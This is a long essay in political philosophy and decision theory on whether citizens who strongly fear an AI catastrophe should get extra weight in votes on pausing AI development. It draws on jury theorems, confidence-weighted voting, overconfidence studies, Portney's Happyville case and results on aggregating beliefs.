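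|---|---|---|
| Everyone for their own interest | B wins 60–40 | B wins 60–40 |
| Everyone for the common good | B wins 100–0 | B wins 80–20 |
| The 40 per cent for their interest, the 60 per cent for the common good | B wins 60–40 | A wins 52–48 |

With these voters, A wins only if some people are mistaken and motives are mixed. The case without mixed motives needs a different mistake, in which only the larger group misjudges its own interests. Wolff would probably accept much of the rebuttal, since he called the possibility of moral error "the key assumption".

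If votes counted in proportion to strength of belief, a mistaken minority could win much more easily. When everyone votes for what they believe is the common good and votes count equally, B wins by 80 to 20. But if votes were weighted by strength of belief, and the fifth who mistakenly chose A held their view more than four times as strongly as everyone else, A would win.

Berndt Rasmussen's result can also fail when people vote for their families. Suppose one option is better for a woman and for society, but the other is better for her family. If she votes for her family and hers is the deciding vote, the option that is worse for society wins. The parent votes for his children's sake, but this does no harm when the risk is extinction, because nobody else's children would survive it either.

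### Matters of conscience

Losing a vote on a matter of conscience can harm people. A pacifist whose country goes to war may feel grief and shame for years, while a voter who only slightly favoured the war would soon have got over losing the vote. The first step of the argument is to weigh how a decision affects people, so this suffering should count.

That seems right, but it gives the parent much less than he wants. Suppose losing would cause him 2 units of distress. Officials could count those 2 units even if they thought his forecast was wrong, because the distress would be real either way. They would have no reason to count the other 30, which are his estimate of how much good a pause would do. They would also have to count the distress of the man who hates the idea of machine-made pictures, and of anyone else the policy upset.

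Conscience has a stronger claim when the law makes people act against it. Britain's Vaccination Act of 1898 let parents claim an exemption if they satisfied magistrates that they sincerely believed vaccination would harm their child's health, without having to show that the belief was true. But the exemption covered only their own child and gave them no extra say over vaccination policy. Similarly, a government could excuse a civil servant from working on an AI project that she thought was deadly. But an exemption would not protect a parent who fears an AI catastrophe, because he objects to what other people are going to do and can escape the danger only if they stop.

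### A right against imposed risk

The parent might say that nobody may gamble with his children's lives without his consent, however many people vote for it. This would be a claim about rights, not a demand for a heavier vote. *Rights and Majorities* (Waldron, 1990) distinguishes whether a decision is right on its merits from whether people reached it legitimately. A Californian may vote for a lower speed limit because it would save lives, but believe that the limit should stay as it is if most people disagree. The parent could likewise vote for a pause but accept the result if most people opposed it. But people who believe in rights think that even a majority cannot make some things legitimate, and he could argue that exposing his children to this risk is one of them.

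Such a right would not depend on how strongly the parent felt. If a town votes to store explosives beside a man's house, he has a complaint whether he is terrified or has hardly thought about it, and so does a baby who lives there. By claiming a right, the parent gives up the idea that strong belief should earn more votes.

In return, he no longer needs his opponents to accept his forecast. The risk does have to be real. If the shed next door is empty, the man's certainty that it is full of explosives gives him no right to have it pulled down. But the neighbour herself puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 2 per cent. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission aims to keep the chance of core damage at a reactor below about one in 10,000 a year, and such an accident need not kill anyone. The parent can therefore argue that the risk is intolerable by her own estimate. This is a much better argument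 than appealing to the strength of his belief, though it would not persuade someone like LeCun, who thinks the danger is smaller than that of an asteroid strike.

A right against imposed risk cannot forbid every risk, or nobody could drive past a school. Someone has to decide how much risk is too much, and voters will disagree about that too. The patient waiting for a cure may also claim a right. Her disease, not her fellow citizens, would kill her, and many people think killing is worse than letting someone die. But a pause would stop people who were trying to help her, which is closer to blocking an ambulance than to failing to call one.

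*Waldron on Democracy* describes voting as a power over other people. Together with enough other votes, a vote can change their legal position against their wishes, and using such a power is permissible only under certain conditions. The parent can remind a majority of this when it votes to let development continue, but it is also a reason not to give him more of that power than his neighbour has.

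### What sacrifice proves

Some campaigners have given up a great deal for their beliefs, or risked it, as Kokotajlo did when he refused to sign OpenAI's agreement. This is good evidence that they mean what they say. For a want like Mr Smith's, such evidence would be enough to justify extra weight.

However strongly people hold a belief, it may still be false. In 1954 a small group around Chicago sincerely expected a great flood on 21 December, but none came. Leon Festinger and two other psychologists, who studied the group, report in *When Prophecy Fails* (1956) that some members had left their jobs and given away possessions.

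Sacrifice is also an unreliable measure of how much people care, because a belief about the future changes how much a person gives up. Someone who expects everyone to be dead in ten years loses little by emptying a pension she never expected to draw, even though the same act looks heroic to a colleague who expects to retire.

Even so, a researcher who gives up a fortune deserves a hearing. She probably isn't bluffing and may have seen something outsiders have not, so it makes sense to ask her what it was.

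### Wants and judgements in the same vote

Most political views combine wants and judgements, which makes it hard to treat the two differently. Mill thought that many voters had one set of preferences on private grounds and another on public grounds. Lovett, in *Voter Motivation*, says that people's motives are often entangled, as when someone opposes gun control because of the group he identifies with. Researchers can estimate which motives most affect an electorate, but they can rarely do this for a single voter.

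Some economists would deny that judgement and preference are distinct. As Brennan and Pettit describe the reasoning, if you sincerely judge that A is better than B, you will be disposed to choose A, and a disposition to choose A is simply a preference for A. So anyone who votes according to her judgement is also voting according to her preference. Brennan and Pettit reject the claim that judging A better disposes you to choose it. An investor may judge that a pause in AI development would be better for the public and still choose development, all things considered, because his savings depend on it. His judgement is only about the common good, so it need not match his overall preference.

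A voting scheme that measures intensity cannot make this distinction, and Jones examines whether pressure groups, vote trading and point voting can be faulted for this. But the illustrator still has a claim, because officials can find out how much income she has lost without measuring her feelings.

The parent can draw one better argument from the mixture of motives, which is that his opponents' votes may not express judgements at all. Lovett cites evidence that fewer than a fifth of American voters mention any policy when interviewers ask what they like about candidates. Voters also change their stated positions so often that many seem to make them up on the spot. Brennan and Pettit suggest why people might vote without much thought for the result. On favourable assumptions, one voter has a one in 12,000 chance of deciding an American presidential election. If his preferred candidate would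 leave him $12,000 better off, the gain gives him only a dollar's worth of reason to vote for that candidate, and his friends' approval may easily be worth more to him.

Unlike people who cast votes like these, the parent is at least voting on a view about AI. Brennan and Pettit propose making voting public, where this would not bring back bribery and intimidation, so that people have to defend their choices to others. That would press lukewarm voters to form a judgement. It would not follow that the parent should have more votes than they do, since a considered judgement can still be wrong, and his neighbour has considered hers too.

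### Vaccines and the cost of delay

If the parent's views deserve extra weight because he holds them strongly, so do strongly held views that he rejects. A mother who is certain that a vaccine will injure her child fears for her family as he does for his. If the law requires the vaccine, it offends her conscience more directly than AI policy offends his. She too can say that the state has no right to impose the risk, and she may have given up a job rather than be vaccinated.

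Other people are just as sure that a pause would be deadly. In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023), Andreessen wrote that slowing AI down would lead to deaths, and called the deaths that AI could have prevented "a form of murder". About 60 million people die each year. Someone who is certain that AI will soon be able to prevent a tenth of these deaths will think that a year's delay would lead to 6 million deaths. If strong beliefs earned extra weight, this person would cancel out some or all of the parent's influence. Each side could also gain weight by predicting more deaths.

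The parent will say that it is unfair to compare him with the mother who opposes vaccines, because large studies have found no link between the measles vaccine and autism, whereas some of the world's leading AI researchers share his fears. He is right that his belief is better supported than hers. But this is an argument from evidence, and a statistician with the same evidence and no strong feelings would deserve just as much attention. Since he and the mother feel equally strongly, intensity cannot be what makes his case better than hers.

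He could accept the consequence and give extra weight to all strong beliefs, including hers. Vaccination policy would then depend partly on how frightened its opponents were. If they made up 1 per cent of voters and cared 100 times as much as everyone else, they could stop a programme that the other 99 per cent supported.

Or he could ask for extra weight only for strong beliefs that a reasonable person might hold. That might exclude the mother's belief, but it would probably include the beliefs of people who fear the consequences of delay, many of whom know the technology well. His neighbour's view that a pause would do little to reduce the risk would also pass the test, but her vote would still count for less than his because she holds that view calmly.

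## Whether confidence is evidence that should count

Strong belief could be a sign that a forecaster knows something, though it doesn't make the forecast true. If people who felt sure about AI were right more often than others, a government that gave their votes extra weight would make fewer mistakes. The parent could then ask for more weight without mentioning what he wants or stands to lose. Mathematicians have worked out how much extra weight a more reliable voter should get, and psychologists have tested whether confident people are more reliable.

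### How much weight a better judge should get

Condorcet's jury theorem, published in 1785, concerns majority votes between two answers, one of them correct, when voters are more likely to be right than wrong. The voters must all address the same question and vote independently, meaning that once we know the correct answer, one person's vote gives us no further information about another's. If each voter is right 60 per cent of the time, the majority in a group of 101 is right about 98 per cent of the time. If each is right only 51 per cent of the time, a group needs about 10,000 members to do as well.

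Under these conditions, losing a vote should make people doubt themselves. Hawthorne shows in *Voting in Search of the Public Good* that the size of a majority can give even sceptical members of the minority reason to think that the better policy won. If each voter is right 60 per cent of the time, someone who began with no opinion should conclude from a ten-vote margin that the majority is about 58 times as likely to be right as wrong. But if most voters are more likely to be wrong than right about AI, as the parent may think, a large majority against a pause is evidence that a pause is the better policy.

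Equal votes stop being the best method when some voters are more reliable than others. A voter who is right with probability *p* should then have a weight of log(*p*/(1 − *p*)), the natural logarithm of her odds of being right:

| Chance of being right | Odds | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 to 1 | 0 |
| 60% | 1.5 to 1 | 0.41 |
| 90% | 9 to 1 | 2.20 |
| 99% | 99 to 1 | 4.60 |
| 99.9% | 999 to 1 | 6.91 |

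Suppose a woman who is right 90 per cent of the time says that a painting is genuine, and three people who are each right 60 per cent of the time say it is a fake. If each opinion is weighted by the natural logarithm of the person's odds of being right, her weight is 2.20 and theirs add up to 1.22, so the group should believe her. Meyen, Sigg and colleagues (2020) explain in *Group Decisions Based on Confidence Weighted Majority Voting* that logarithms are used because independent opinions multiply the odds, and logarithms turn multiplication into addition. If the painting was initially equally likely to be genuine or fake, her opinion makes the odds 9 to 1 that it is genuine. Each contrary opinion divides those odds by 1.5, which leaves about 2.7 to 1, or a 73 per cent chance that she is right.

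She would outweigh five such people but not six. These four voters do best by always following her, which makes them right 90 per cent of the time. With one vote each and ties settled by a coin toss, they would be right only 76 per cent of the time.

The formula weights people by how often they are right, not by how sure they feel. If someone who is right 60 per cent of the time says he is 99 per cent sure, and the group takes him at his word, he gets more than 11 times the weight he should.

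Brighouse and Fleurbaey generally reject giving extra votes even to people who really are better judges. An expert may know how to achieve a goal, but that doesn't mean she understands other people's interests better or is more inclined to advance them. They expect experts to have more influence than other people, but only by giving reasons that persuade voters. In a footnote, they allow that giving more power to the better informed may be acceptable if all voters share the same interests and differ only in what they know.

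AI risk campaigners think their own case fits this exception, since nobody wants to die. The exception does fit the question of whether AI will kill everyone, but it is a worse fit for the question of whether to pause, because an investor or a patient waiting for a cure has more to lose from a pause than the parent does. Brighouse and Fleurbaey think that once interests diverge, better-informed people should use their knowledge in the debate before the vote and not in the vote itself.

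### Being sure and caring a lot

The person who cares most is not always the most confident. The parent cares six times as much about the policy as the neighbour does, but he thinks there is a 55 per cent chance that AI will kill everyone, which makes him almost undecided. The neighbour puts the chance at 2 per cent, so she is 98 per cent sure that it won't. If a panel took their stated confidence at face value and weighted their answers by it, his "yes" would get a weight of 0.20 and her "no" a weight of 3.89, so her answer would count about 19 times as much as his.

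To choose a policy, the panel's members have to judge whether a pause is the better bet on the evidence available. Asking them whether a pause would avert a catastrophe would not help the parent, because he gives that a 4 per cent chance and she gives it half a per cent, so both would answer no. He wants the pause anyway, for the same reason that people insure houses they don't expect to burn down. He may be very sure that a pause is the better bet, but we can't tell that from how much he cares.

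### Adding up intensities

The people in the town of 100 described earlier all count a catastrophe as a loss of 1,000 units and a pause as a loss of 10, and differ only in their forecasts. Suppose 20 of them now agree with the parent that a pause would lower the risk by 4 percentage points, and 80 agree with the neighbour that it would lower it by half a point. The 20 favour the pause by 600 units in total, and the 80 oppose it by 400. A majority vote rejects the pause 80 to 20, but the intensities sum to 200 units in its favour.

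The same calculation works for any beliefs. If the loss is *L*, the cost is *c*, and person *i* expects the pause to cut the risk by *qᵢ*, her support for the pause is *qᵢL* − *c*. Total support across *n* people is *n*(*q̄L* − *c*), where *q̄* is the mean of their beliefs. This is positive exactly when the mean is above *c*/*L*, which here is one percentage point. Under majority rule, the pause wins when more than half the voters expect a cut of more than one point, so the result depends on the median belief.

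| Rule | Belief that decides | Value of a pause per person, on that belief | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | median, 0.5 points | −5 | development continues |
| Sum of intensities | mean, 1.2 points | +2 | a pause |

These numbers are invented and aren't evidence about AI, but they illustrate that when people want the same things, adding up their intensities amounts to averaging their forecasts. A single convert could reverse the town's policy because going from 14 to 15 people on the parent's side raised the average forecast from 0.99 points to 1.025.

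Whether averaging is wise depends partly on the people with extreme views. In 1907 the statistician Francis Galton considered how a jury should settle on damages when each member proposes a different sum. He wrote that taking the average would give "a voting power to 'cranks' in proportion to their crankiness", and recommended the median instead. In the example, if 99 people agreed with the neighbour, their opposition would total 495 units. One man who thought a pause would lower the risk by 51 points would favour it by 500 units, enough to outweigh the other 99.

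Soon afterwards Galton published the results of a competition at a livestock fair, in which 787 people guessed how much meat an ox would yield. The median guess was 1,207 pounds and the correct answer was 1,198. The average, which Galton worked out later, was 1,197. The cranks did no harm there because the high guesses roughly balanced the low ones. Forecasts of a very small risk are less likely to balance, because they can be far too high but can't go below zero unless someone thinks a pause would make things worse.

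Adding up intensities also rewards exaggeration. One of the 20 could claim that a pause would lower the risk by 40 points, and his preference would count for 390 units instead of 30. The neighbour has less room to exaggerate, because claiming that a pause would do nothing would raise her opposition only from 5 to 10. To match him, she would have to claim that a pause would increase the risk, perhaps by letting a less careful developer take the lead. Schemes such as quadratic voting try to discourage exaggeration by charging for extra influence. An ordinary vote removes the temptation, since exaggerating can't make a vote count for more.

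The median also has a weakness, because many people treat a small risk as no risk. Suppose that 40 of the 100 people in another town have read an engineer's report on a crack in the local dam, and correctly believe that repairs would lower the chance of a deadly flood by 3 percentage points. The other 60 haven't read it and assume that dams don't fail. If the loss and the cost are the same as before, the repairs are well worth making, but the town votes them down by 60 to 40. Adding up intensities would get the dam repaired, because the people with the best information also have the highest estimates, which raise the average forecast to 1.2 points.

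The result also depends on how we average the forecasts. If we average the 100 people's log-odds, the measure used in the jury formula, instead of their probabilities, the result is a cut of only 0.76 points, too little to justify the pause. This method reduces the influence of the 20, but it gives a lot of influence to anyone who puts the chance extremely close to zero. A government that adds up intensities has in effect chosen one method of combining forecasts over the others, probably without meaning to.

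### Whether confident people are right more often

In simple tasks, people often have a good idea of how much they know. Meyen and colleagues put 21 students into seven groups of three. Each student watched a different rapid series of red and blue disks, judged whether it came from a fair coin or a biased one that came up red 60 per cent of the time, and gave a confidence between 50 and 100 per cent. The students then discussed the question in their groups. The students' confidence followed the strength of the evidence they had seen quite closely, with a correlation of 0.73.

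When the researchers combined the individual answers by simple majority, the result matched what the evidence favoured in 66.7 per cent of trials. Weighting the answers by confidence raised this to 76.2 per cent. The groups' own discussions did equally well, although they gave confident members less extra influence than the formula recommends. But in half of the trials, the researchers chose the disks so that one student had good reason to be confident and the other two should have been unsure and leaned the other way. Weighting would probably help less on questions that were not chosen in this way.

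A student's main reason to feel sure in this experiment was that she had seen a clear pattern. People can become sure of their political views in many other ways. In *Overconfidence in Political Behavior*, Ortoleva and Snowberg (2015) used a 2010 online survey of more than 3,000 American adults. Respondents estimated current unemployment and inflation rates and the rates a year later, and said how confident they were in each answer. Ortoleva and Snowberg then calculated how much more confidence each person expressed than others whose answers were equally accurate.

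People who were more overconfident by this measure held more extreme political views and, according to official records, were more likely to vote. A one standard deviation increase in overconfidence was associated with a 7 to 19 per cent increase in turnout. The link with turnout was no longer statistically significant once the researchers controlled for age, media use and economic circumstances together. If the link is real, elections already give overconfident people more than their share of influence, and weighting votes by confidence would give them even more.

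Some people who reject well-established science are very sure of themselves. *Knowledge overconfidence is associated with anti-consensus views on controversial scientific issues* (Light, Fernbach and colleagues, 2022) reports five studies covering seven issues on which scientists largely agree. The strongest opponents of the consensus knew the least and thought they knew the most. *People with more extreme attitudes towards science have self-confidence in their understanding* (Fonseca, Pettitt and colleagues, 2023) reports a survey of 2,051 British adults, in which people who strongly trusted or strongly distrusted those in charge of genetic science were surer that they understood it than people in the middle. On a test of 12 true-or-false questions, only the most trusting showed knowledge that justified their greater confidence. The most distrustful group had just 47 members, so its exact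 scores are uncertain.

The evidence is mixed. *Examining the Gap between Science and Public Opinion about Genetically Modified Food* reports that people who thought they knew more were more likely to agree with scientists that genetically modified food is safe and that humans are causing global warming. Feeling well informed therefore goes with being right for some questions and samples, and with being wrong for others.

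We can't tell from these studies whether the parent is overconfident. The researchers could score people's answers because scientists had largely settled the questions, but leading AI researchers' estimates of the probability of catastrophe differ by a factor of a hundred or more. A person who is sure that AI is harmless may be as overconfident as one who is sure that it will kill everyone. The studies are a reason for officials not to rely on how sure either person feels. A record of accurate forecasts about AI would be better evidence.

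### When many people agree for the same reason

The parent might point out that he isn't alone, since thousands of campaigners and some eminent scientists share his fears. How much their agreement adds to the evidence depends on whether they reached their views independently. Ortoleva and Snowberg give the example of a woman who sees that many of her neighbours are out of work and concludes that the national economy is in serious trouble. If they all lost their jobs when one factory closed, she has learned much less than she thinks. Ortoleva and Snowberg call this mistake correlational neglect and argue that it helps explain overconfidence.

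They also use a formula for how much such repetition is worth. If the errors in *n* pieces of information have a correlation of *ρ* with each other, together they are worth only *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*) independent ones. We can apply this to forecasts. If the errors of 100 forecasters have a correlation of just 0.1, their average is worth about as much as that of nine independent forecasters. With the same correlation, a million forecasters would be worth no more than ten independent ones.

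A new member of a campaign group might hear 40 people in a month say that AI will probably kill everyone. If they all took the idea from the same book, he has learned little more than he would have by reading it. An engineer at an AI company whose 40 colleagues all say the danger is exaggerated should be equally cautious about treating their number as evidence, especially if their managers gave them the same briefing.

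Even people who never meet can make the same mistake if they rely on the same evidence. Meyen and colleagues give the example of radiologists who all examine one X-ray. If one X-ray in ten is misleading, a thousand radiologists who read it perfectly will still be wrong. In *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, Dietrich and List describe the same problem in courtrooms and many expert panels. It affects forecasts of AI catastrophe too, because nobody has seen such a catastrophe and people on both sides rely on many of the same experiments and arguments.

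Avoiding shared evidence would not solve the problem, because people need good information to judge well. In *Jury Theorems*, Dietrich and Spiekermann (2016) argue that voters' independence is in fundamental tension with their competence. This is one reason they doubt the conclusion of many jury theorems that huge groups are infallible.

John Rawls thought that jury theorems could not apply to a democracy, because citizens discuss politics with one another. Hawthorne replies that people can debate a question and still vote independently, as long as each then follows her own judgement. Hawthorne's versions of the theorem also allow some dependence, and show how a group's chance of being right increases as its members become more independent. Estlund (in Estlund and colleagues) likewise thinks that the problem is deference, not communication. Learning something from a discussion makes a voter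 a better judge, but a voter who simply copies a leader adds nothing to what the leader already knew.

Estlund adds that a faction that votes on its position may do better than one that follows a leader. Suppose nine people are each right 60 per cent of the time. If they vote independently, the majority is right 73 per cent of the time. If they form three groups of three, and each group casts all its votes for the view most of its members hold, the figure falls to 72 per cent. If each group instead follows one member, it falls to 65 per cent. A campaign whose members argue with one another therefore provides better evidence than one of the same size whose members repeat what its founder says.

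Agreement is stronger evidence when it comes from people who used to disagree. Geoffrey Hinton spent decades developing neural networks before he became alarmed about them in 2023, so his warning adds more than that of someone who joined a campaign because her friends had. Yoshua Bengio's warning adds something too, but he has worked closely with Hinton and knows the same research, so the two warnings aren't fully independent. Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with them, also knows this research and isn't alarmed. Anyone who counts Hinton's and Bengio's views as independent evidence of danger should count LeCun's as evidence against it.

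### Who decides who knows better

In *Democratic Authority* (2008), Estlund accepts that political questions can have right answers and that some people may be better at finding them, but he denies that this entitles them to rule. Even if some people do understand AI risk better than everyone else, his reply to their claim to rule would be "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" A doctor may be right about what her neighbour should eat, but that doesn't entitle her to control his diet.

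Estlund argues that power over other people needs a justification that every reasonable point of view could accept. Reasonable people disagree about who the wise are, so no particular group can meet this condition. Even a group that passes a fair test of knowledge may share biases that nobody has noticed. If AI researchers had extra votes, for example, much of the extra power would go to well-paid people whose careers depend on AI. If members of safety organisations had them, much of it would go to people who took those jobs because they were already worried.

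A campaigner might answer that passengers trust their lives to a pilot without holding a vote, but pilots have to pass a public test that almost nobody disputes, and passengers choose to board. Brighouse and Fleurbaey follow Estlund on the related question of whether people with better moral judgement should have more power. They would allow this only where the difference can be measured in a publicly defensible way, as when age is used to decide when children may vote. They would treat all adults equally, partly because an official finding that someone has poor judgement would be humiliating.

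The parent's better reply is that majority rule also gives some people power over others. Estlund defends democracy by arguing that people can accept it without first agreeing on who is wise, and that it tends to do better than choosing policies at random. The parent could accept the first point but deny the second about AI, because voters have no experience of the danger and may do worse than chance. If he is right, that is a serious objection to deciding the matter by majority vote, but it doesn't show that he should decide instead, since his opponents could make the same complaint about his judgement.

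He can still change the result by persuading people. If he gives his neighbour a good reason to think a pause would lower the risk by 2 points instead of half a point, her total rises from −5 to +10, and she will vote for the pause because of her own forecast.

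## What a government should do with beliefs it does not share

Suppose the parent persuades most of his fellow citizens that a pause would make them safer, but not the officials who advise the government. The officials must then decide whether to act on the public's forecast or their own. Economists and lawyers argued about this long before AI became a political issue, mostly over drinking water and nuclear power.

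### Happyville

In *Trouble in Happyville*, the economist Paul Portney (1992) imagined a town of 1,000 adults whose drinking water contains a natural contaminant. Every resident believes it may be causing the town's above-average cancer rate, and each is willing to pay $1,000 a year to have it removed. The town's director of environmental protection has had it tested by the ten best risk assessors in the world, including several who work for a group that campaigns against environmental cancer. All ten find no sign that it causes cancer, even at much higher doses, and would stake their reputations on its being harmless. The director has explained this skilfully and often, but the residents distrust all officials and are still frightened. Portney asked what removing the contaminant would be worth each year: $1 million, nothing, or something in between.

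The case for $1 million is that economists generally measure a benefit by what people will pay for it, and seldom ask whether their reasons are good. A pharmacist will sell vitamin pills to a customer who doesn't need them. The residents would also be spending their own money and harming nobody else.

The case against treating the water is that the residents want to buy a lower risk of cancer, which the treatment would not give them. If a man pays $1,000 for a gold ring and gets a brass one, nobody would say he received a $1,000 benefit just because he was willing to pay that much. The money could also do more good elsewhere. If the residents value preventing a death at $10 million, a common American figure, $1,000 a year would be a sensible price for removing a one in 10,000 annual risk of dying. A risk of that size would cause an average of one death in Happyville every ten years. Spending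 the same money on safer roads might prevent some deaths, while treating the water would not.

Portney then changed the story so that the contaminant came from industry and someone had sued the polluter. It is harder for readers who had answered $1 million to say that the polluter should pay that much in damages every year, because the polluter would be paying for the residents' mistake. The first answer seems appealing largely because the residents would pay for the treatment themselves. A pause in AI development is more like the lawsuit, since the parent wants his neighbour, patients and shareholders to make sacrifices for a policy based on a forecast that many of them reject.

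Real people sometimes answer much as Happyville's residents would. *Responsible Precautions for Uncertain Environmental Risks* (Viscusi, Huber and Bell, 2019) reports a survey of 4,462 Americans. They read that tests had found traces of prescription drugs in drinking water, and that scientists did not know whether such small doses could cause serious harm. On average, they were willing to pay $157 a year to eliminate the risk. At $10 million per death, that spending is worthwhile only if the traces kill more than 5,000 Americans a year, about as many as die from injuries at work. The World Health Organization reviewed the evidence, found that the doses were typically less than a thousandth of the smallest that would have a medical effect, and did not recommend action.

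In another of the surveys, people who thought a weedkiller in the water endangered them said they would pay $229 a year to remove it, and people who weren't sure said they would pay $168. Viscusi and colleagues think these answers are sincere but a poor basis for policy, because regulators could use the money to reduce larger and better-known risks. But paying when unsure isn't always a mistake. Someone who thinks there is a one in four chance that her brakes are faulty should have them checked.

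### Technocrats and populists

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2001), in *The Laws of Fear*, contrasts two views about such cases. Technocrats think regulators should follow the scientific evidence and try to correct the public's mistakes. Populists distrust experts and think that in a democracy the law should respond to what people fear.

Experts and the public would often regulate different things. In the late 1980s the US Environmental Protection Agency compared its experts' views of health risks with the public's. Radioactive waste and radiation from nuclear accidents were among the public's top five concerns, but the experts did not rank them at all. The experts rated indoor radon, a natural radioactive gas, as a high risk, while the public put it near the bottom. The agency noticed that its policies and spending seemed to follow the public's list.

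Sunstein mostly sides with the technocrats, drawing on research by the psychologist Paul Slovic. People tend to judge how common a danger is by how easily they can think of an example, so they overestimate deaths from tornadoes and murder and underestimate deaths from asthma and diabetes. This habit could lead people to overestimate the danger from AI because films give them vivid examples of machines killing people, or to underestimate it because they can't remember a real AI catastrophe. Slovic found a similar effect on flood plains, where people are far less likely to buy insurance if there hasn't been a flood recently.

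Slovic has more sympathy with the populists and credits ordinary people with a "rival rationality". Kahan, Slovic and colleagues argue in *Fear of Democracy* (2005) that people tend to form beliefs about risk that fit their picture of a good society, so experts who set aside the public's fears and weigh only costs and benefits also set aside the values those fears express. Kahan and Slovic add in *Cultural Evaluations of Risk* (2006) that anyone genuinely committed to democracy cannot simply dismiss such fears as errors of reasoning. Sunstein replies in *Misfearing* (2006) that these cultural differences are themselves a product of people's limited rationality and arise partly because people influence one another.

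Both sides may be right about different people. Suppose a woman fears the chemicals from a factory partly because its owners never asked the town before they built it. If she learned the chemicals were harmless, she would still object to how the owners behaved, and officials could respond to that objection without sharing her fear. Similarly, some people who say they are afraid of AI may mean that a few companies should not decide everyone's future. They have a claim to more public control over those companies, whether or not AI is dangerous.

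The parent, by contrast, differs from his neighbour only in his forecast, so once officials have set that aside, he has no further value for them to respect. Some people's confidence in AI may also express a value, such as admiration for enterprise. Kahan and colleagues think culture helps explain disagreements among experts too, so technocrats can't assume that their own advisers' beliefs are free of its influence.

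### Fear as a harm

Fear, like the distress of losing a vote on a matter of conscience, is a real harm even if the belief behind it is false. In *Fear Assessment*, the legal scholar Matthew Adler (2004) argues that regulators should count fear as a cost alongside deaths and injuries. Regulators already put a price on a day of headaches or coughing, and Adler would have them do the same for a day of fear. They would predict how many "fear-days" a regulation would prevent, and interview people to find out what they would pay to avoid one. But he does not think perceived risk should settle the policy, because fear is only one of many costs and benefits.

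Suppose each resident of Happyville has 100 anxious days a year and values avoiding each one at $3. Ending the anxiety would then be worth $300 per resident, or $300,000 for the town. The residents would pay $1,000 each because they want more than peace of mind. Most would pay far less for a pill that ended their anxiety but left the contaminant in the water, and some would refuse it even if it were free. The parent would probably refuse such a pill too. His distress is real, but he would consider a pause a failure if it relieved his distress and left his children in danger.

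Fear also changes what people do, which can give officials another reason to act. *Regulation in Happyville* (Salanié and Treich 2009) compares a populist director, who goes by the citizens' beliefs, with a paternalistic one, who goes by his own. Salanié and Treich find that even the paternalist may clean water he believes is safe, because he has to consider how the citizens' fear affects their behavior. For example, if frightened residents each spend $400 a year on bottled water and treating the supply costs $350 per resident, treatment would save them money even though the water was never dangerous. Similarly, a young man who expects AI to kill him may drop out of medical school, which is a loss to him and the patients he would have treated, even if he is wrong.

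These costs justify relieving fear by the cheapest honest means, which may not be the policy frightened people want. If Happyville's residents would trust a laboratory they chose themselves, and its results would halve their anxiety, the tests would be worth up to $150,000. Independent inspections of AI companies might reassure some campaigners at much less cost than a pause. A pause might not even reassure the parent if he thought developers abroad would carry on.

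American courts have considered whether a government must take fear into account. In 1979 one of the two reactors at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. The owners later wanted to restart the other one. According to the U.S. Supreme Court's account, an association of local residents argued that this would cause severe psychological damage to people living nearby. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission decided not to hear evidence about this, and the residents went to court.

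A federal appeals court sided with the residents in *People Against Nuclear Energy v. United States Nuclear Regulatory Commission*. One judge objected that officials would now have to consider people's fears "no matter how scientifically ignorant and divorced from reality" they were. The Supreme Court reversed the decision in 1983, holding in *Metropolitan Edison v. People Against Nuclear Energy* that the law at issue concerned the physical environment and did not require agencies to evaluate the effects of "risk, *qua* risk". The ruling settled what that statute required but left open whether a good government would take the residents' distress into account.

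### Agreement for conflicting reasons

Everyone in Happyville wants the treatment for the same reason. When citizens agree on a policy for conflicting reasons, it is less clear that officials should give them what they want. Economists usually accept the Pareto principle, under which a society should prefer one option to another if every member does.

Gilboa and colleagues describe a duel between two gentlemen, each of whom values winning at 1 and dying at −5. If each is 85 per cent sure of winning, each expects to gain 0.85 × 1 − 0.15 × 5, or 0.1, and so prefers to fight. But one will win and the other will die, so their combined result is certain to be 1 − 5, or −4, which is worse than the 0 they would get by staying at home. Under the Pareto principle, society should still prefer the duel because both men do. Gilboa and colleagues reject that conclusion, though they don't argue that anyone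 should stop the fight.

The philosopher and economist Philippe Mongin named this kind of agreement in *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle* (2015, written in 1997). He imagines a poor country with old traditions that could build a bridge to a fast-growing neighbour. Some citizens want the bridge because they expect foreign goods and people to sweep away a way of life they consider backward. The others love that way of life and want the bridge because they expect it to bring only a little more convenience. An international organisation would pay for the bridge, but Mongin thinks the citizens' agreement gives it no reason to.

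He argues that a preference alone doesn't give an observer a reason to favour the bridge, so the observer has to look at the citizens' reasons, which conflict. He doesn't assume that anyone in the country is irrational, and his argument doesn't show that the bridge is a bad idea.

### Combining beliefs and values

A government might hope to avoid the problem by working out one set of probabilities and one set of values for the whole society, and then choosing as a single rational person would. Hylland and Zeckhauser (1979), in *The Impossibility of Bayesian Group Decision Making*, considered procedures that meet four conditions:

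1. The society's probabilities depend only on its members' probabilities.
2. Its values depend only on its members' values.
3. If all the members give an event the same probability, so does the society.
4. The society never chooses an option if everyone prefers another.

They proved that the only procedures that meet all four take the society's probabilities from one person, whom economists call a dictator, and ignore everyone else's.

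A bet shows why the conditions conflict. *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance* (Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler, 2013) gives an example in which Ann thinks there is a two in three chance that oil will cost more than $100 a barrel in a year, and Bill thinks there is a one in three chance. If they bet a dollar on it, each expects to gain 33 cents. If a bookmaker charges each of them 10 cents, they still want to bet, because each expects to gain 23 cents. But between them they will end up 20 cents poorer, whatever happens to the price of oil. If a government that cares equally about both of them goes by that combined loss, it will reject a bet that both of them want.

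This conflict arises only when people differ in both beliefs and values. Ann and Bill differ in values because each wants the dollar. In the town of 100 people described earlier, everyone valued the outcomes alike, so a government that averaged their forecasts would never overrule a unanimous town. If every forecast was high enough to justify a pause, the average would be too.

Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler weaken the fourth condition so that society must follow a unanimous view only when everyone also agrees on how likely the possible outcomes are. They proved that society's probabilities must then be a weighted average of its members' probabilities, and its values a weighted sum of their values (further conditions rule out negative weights). Officials would combine people's views on how likely each outcome is, separately combine their views on how good or bad it would be, and only then work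 out which policy was best. This method gives −4 for the duel.

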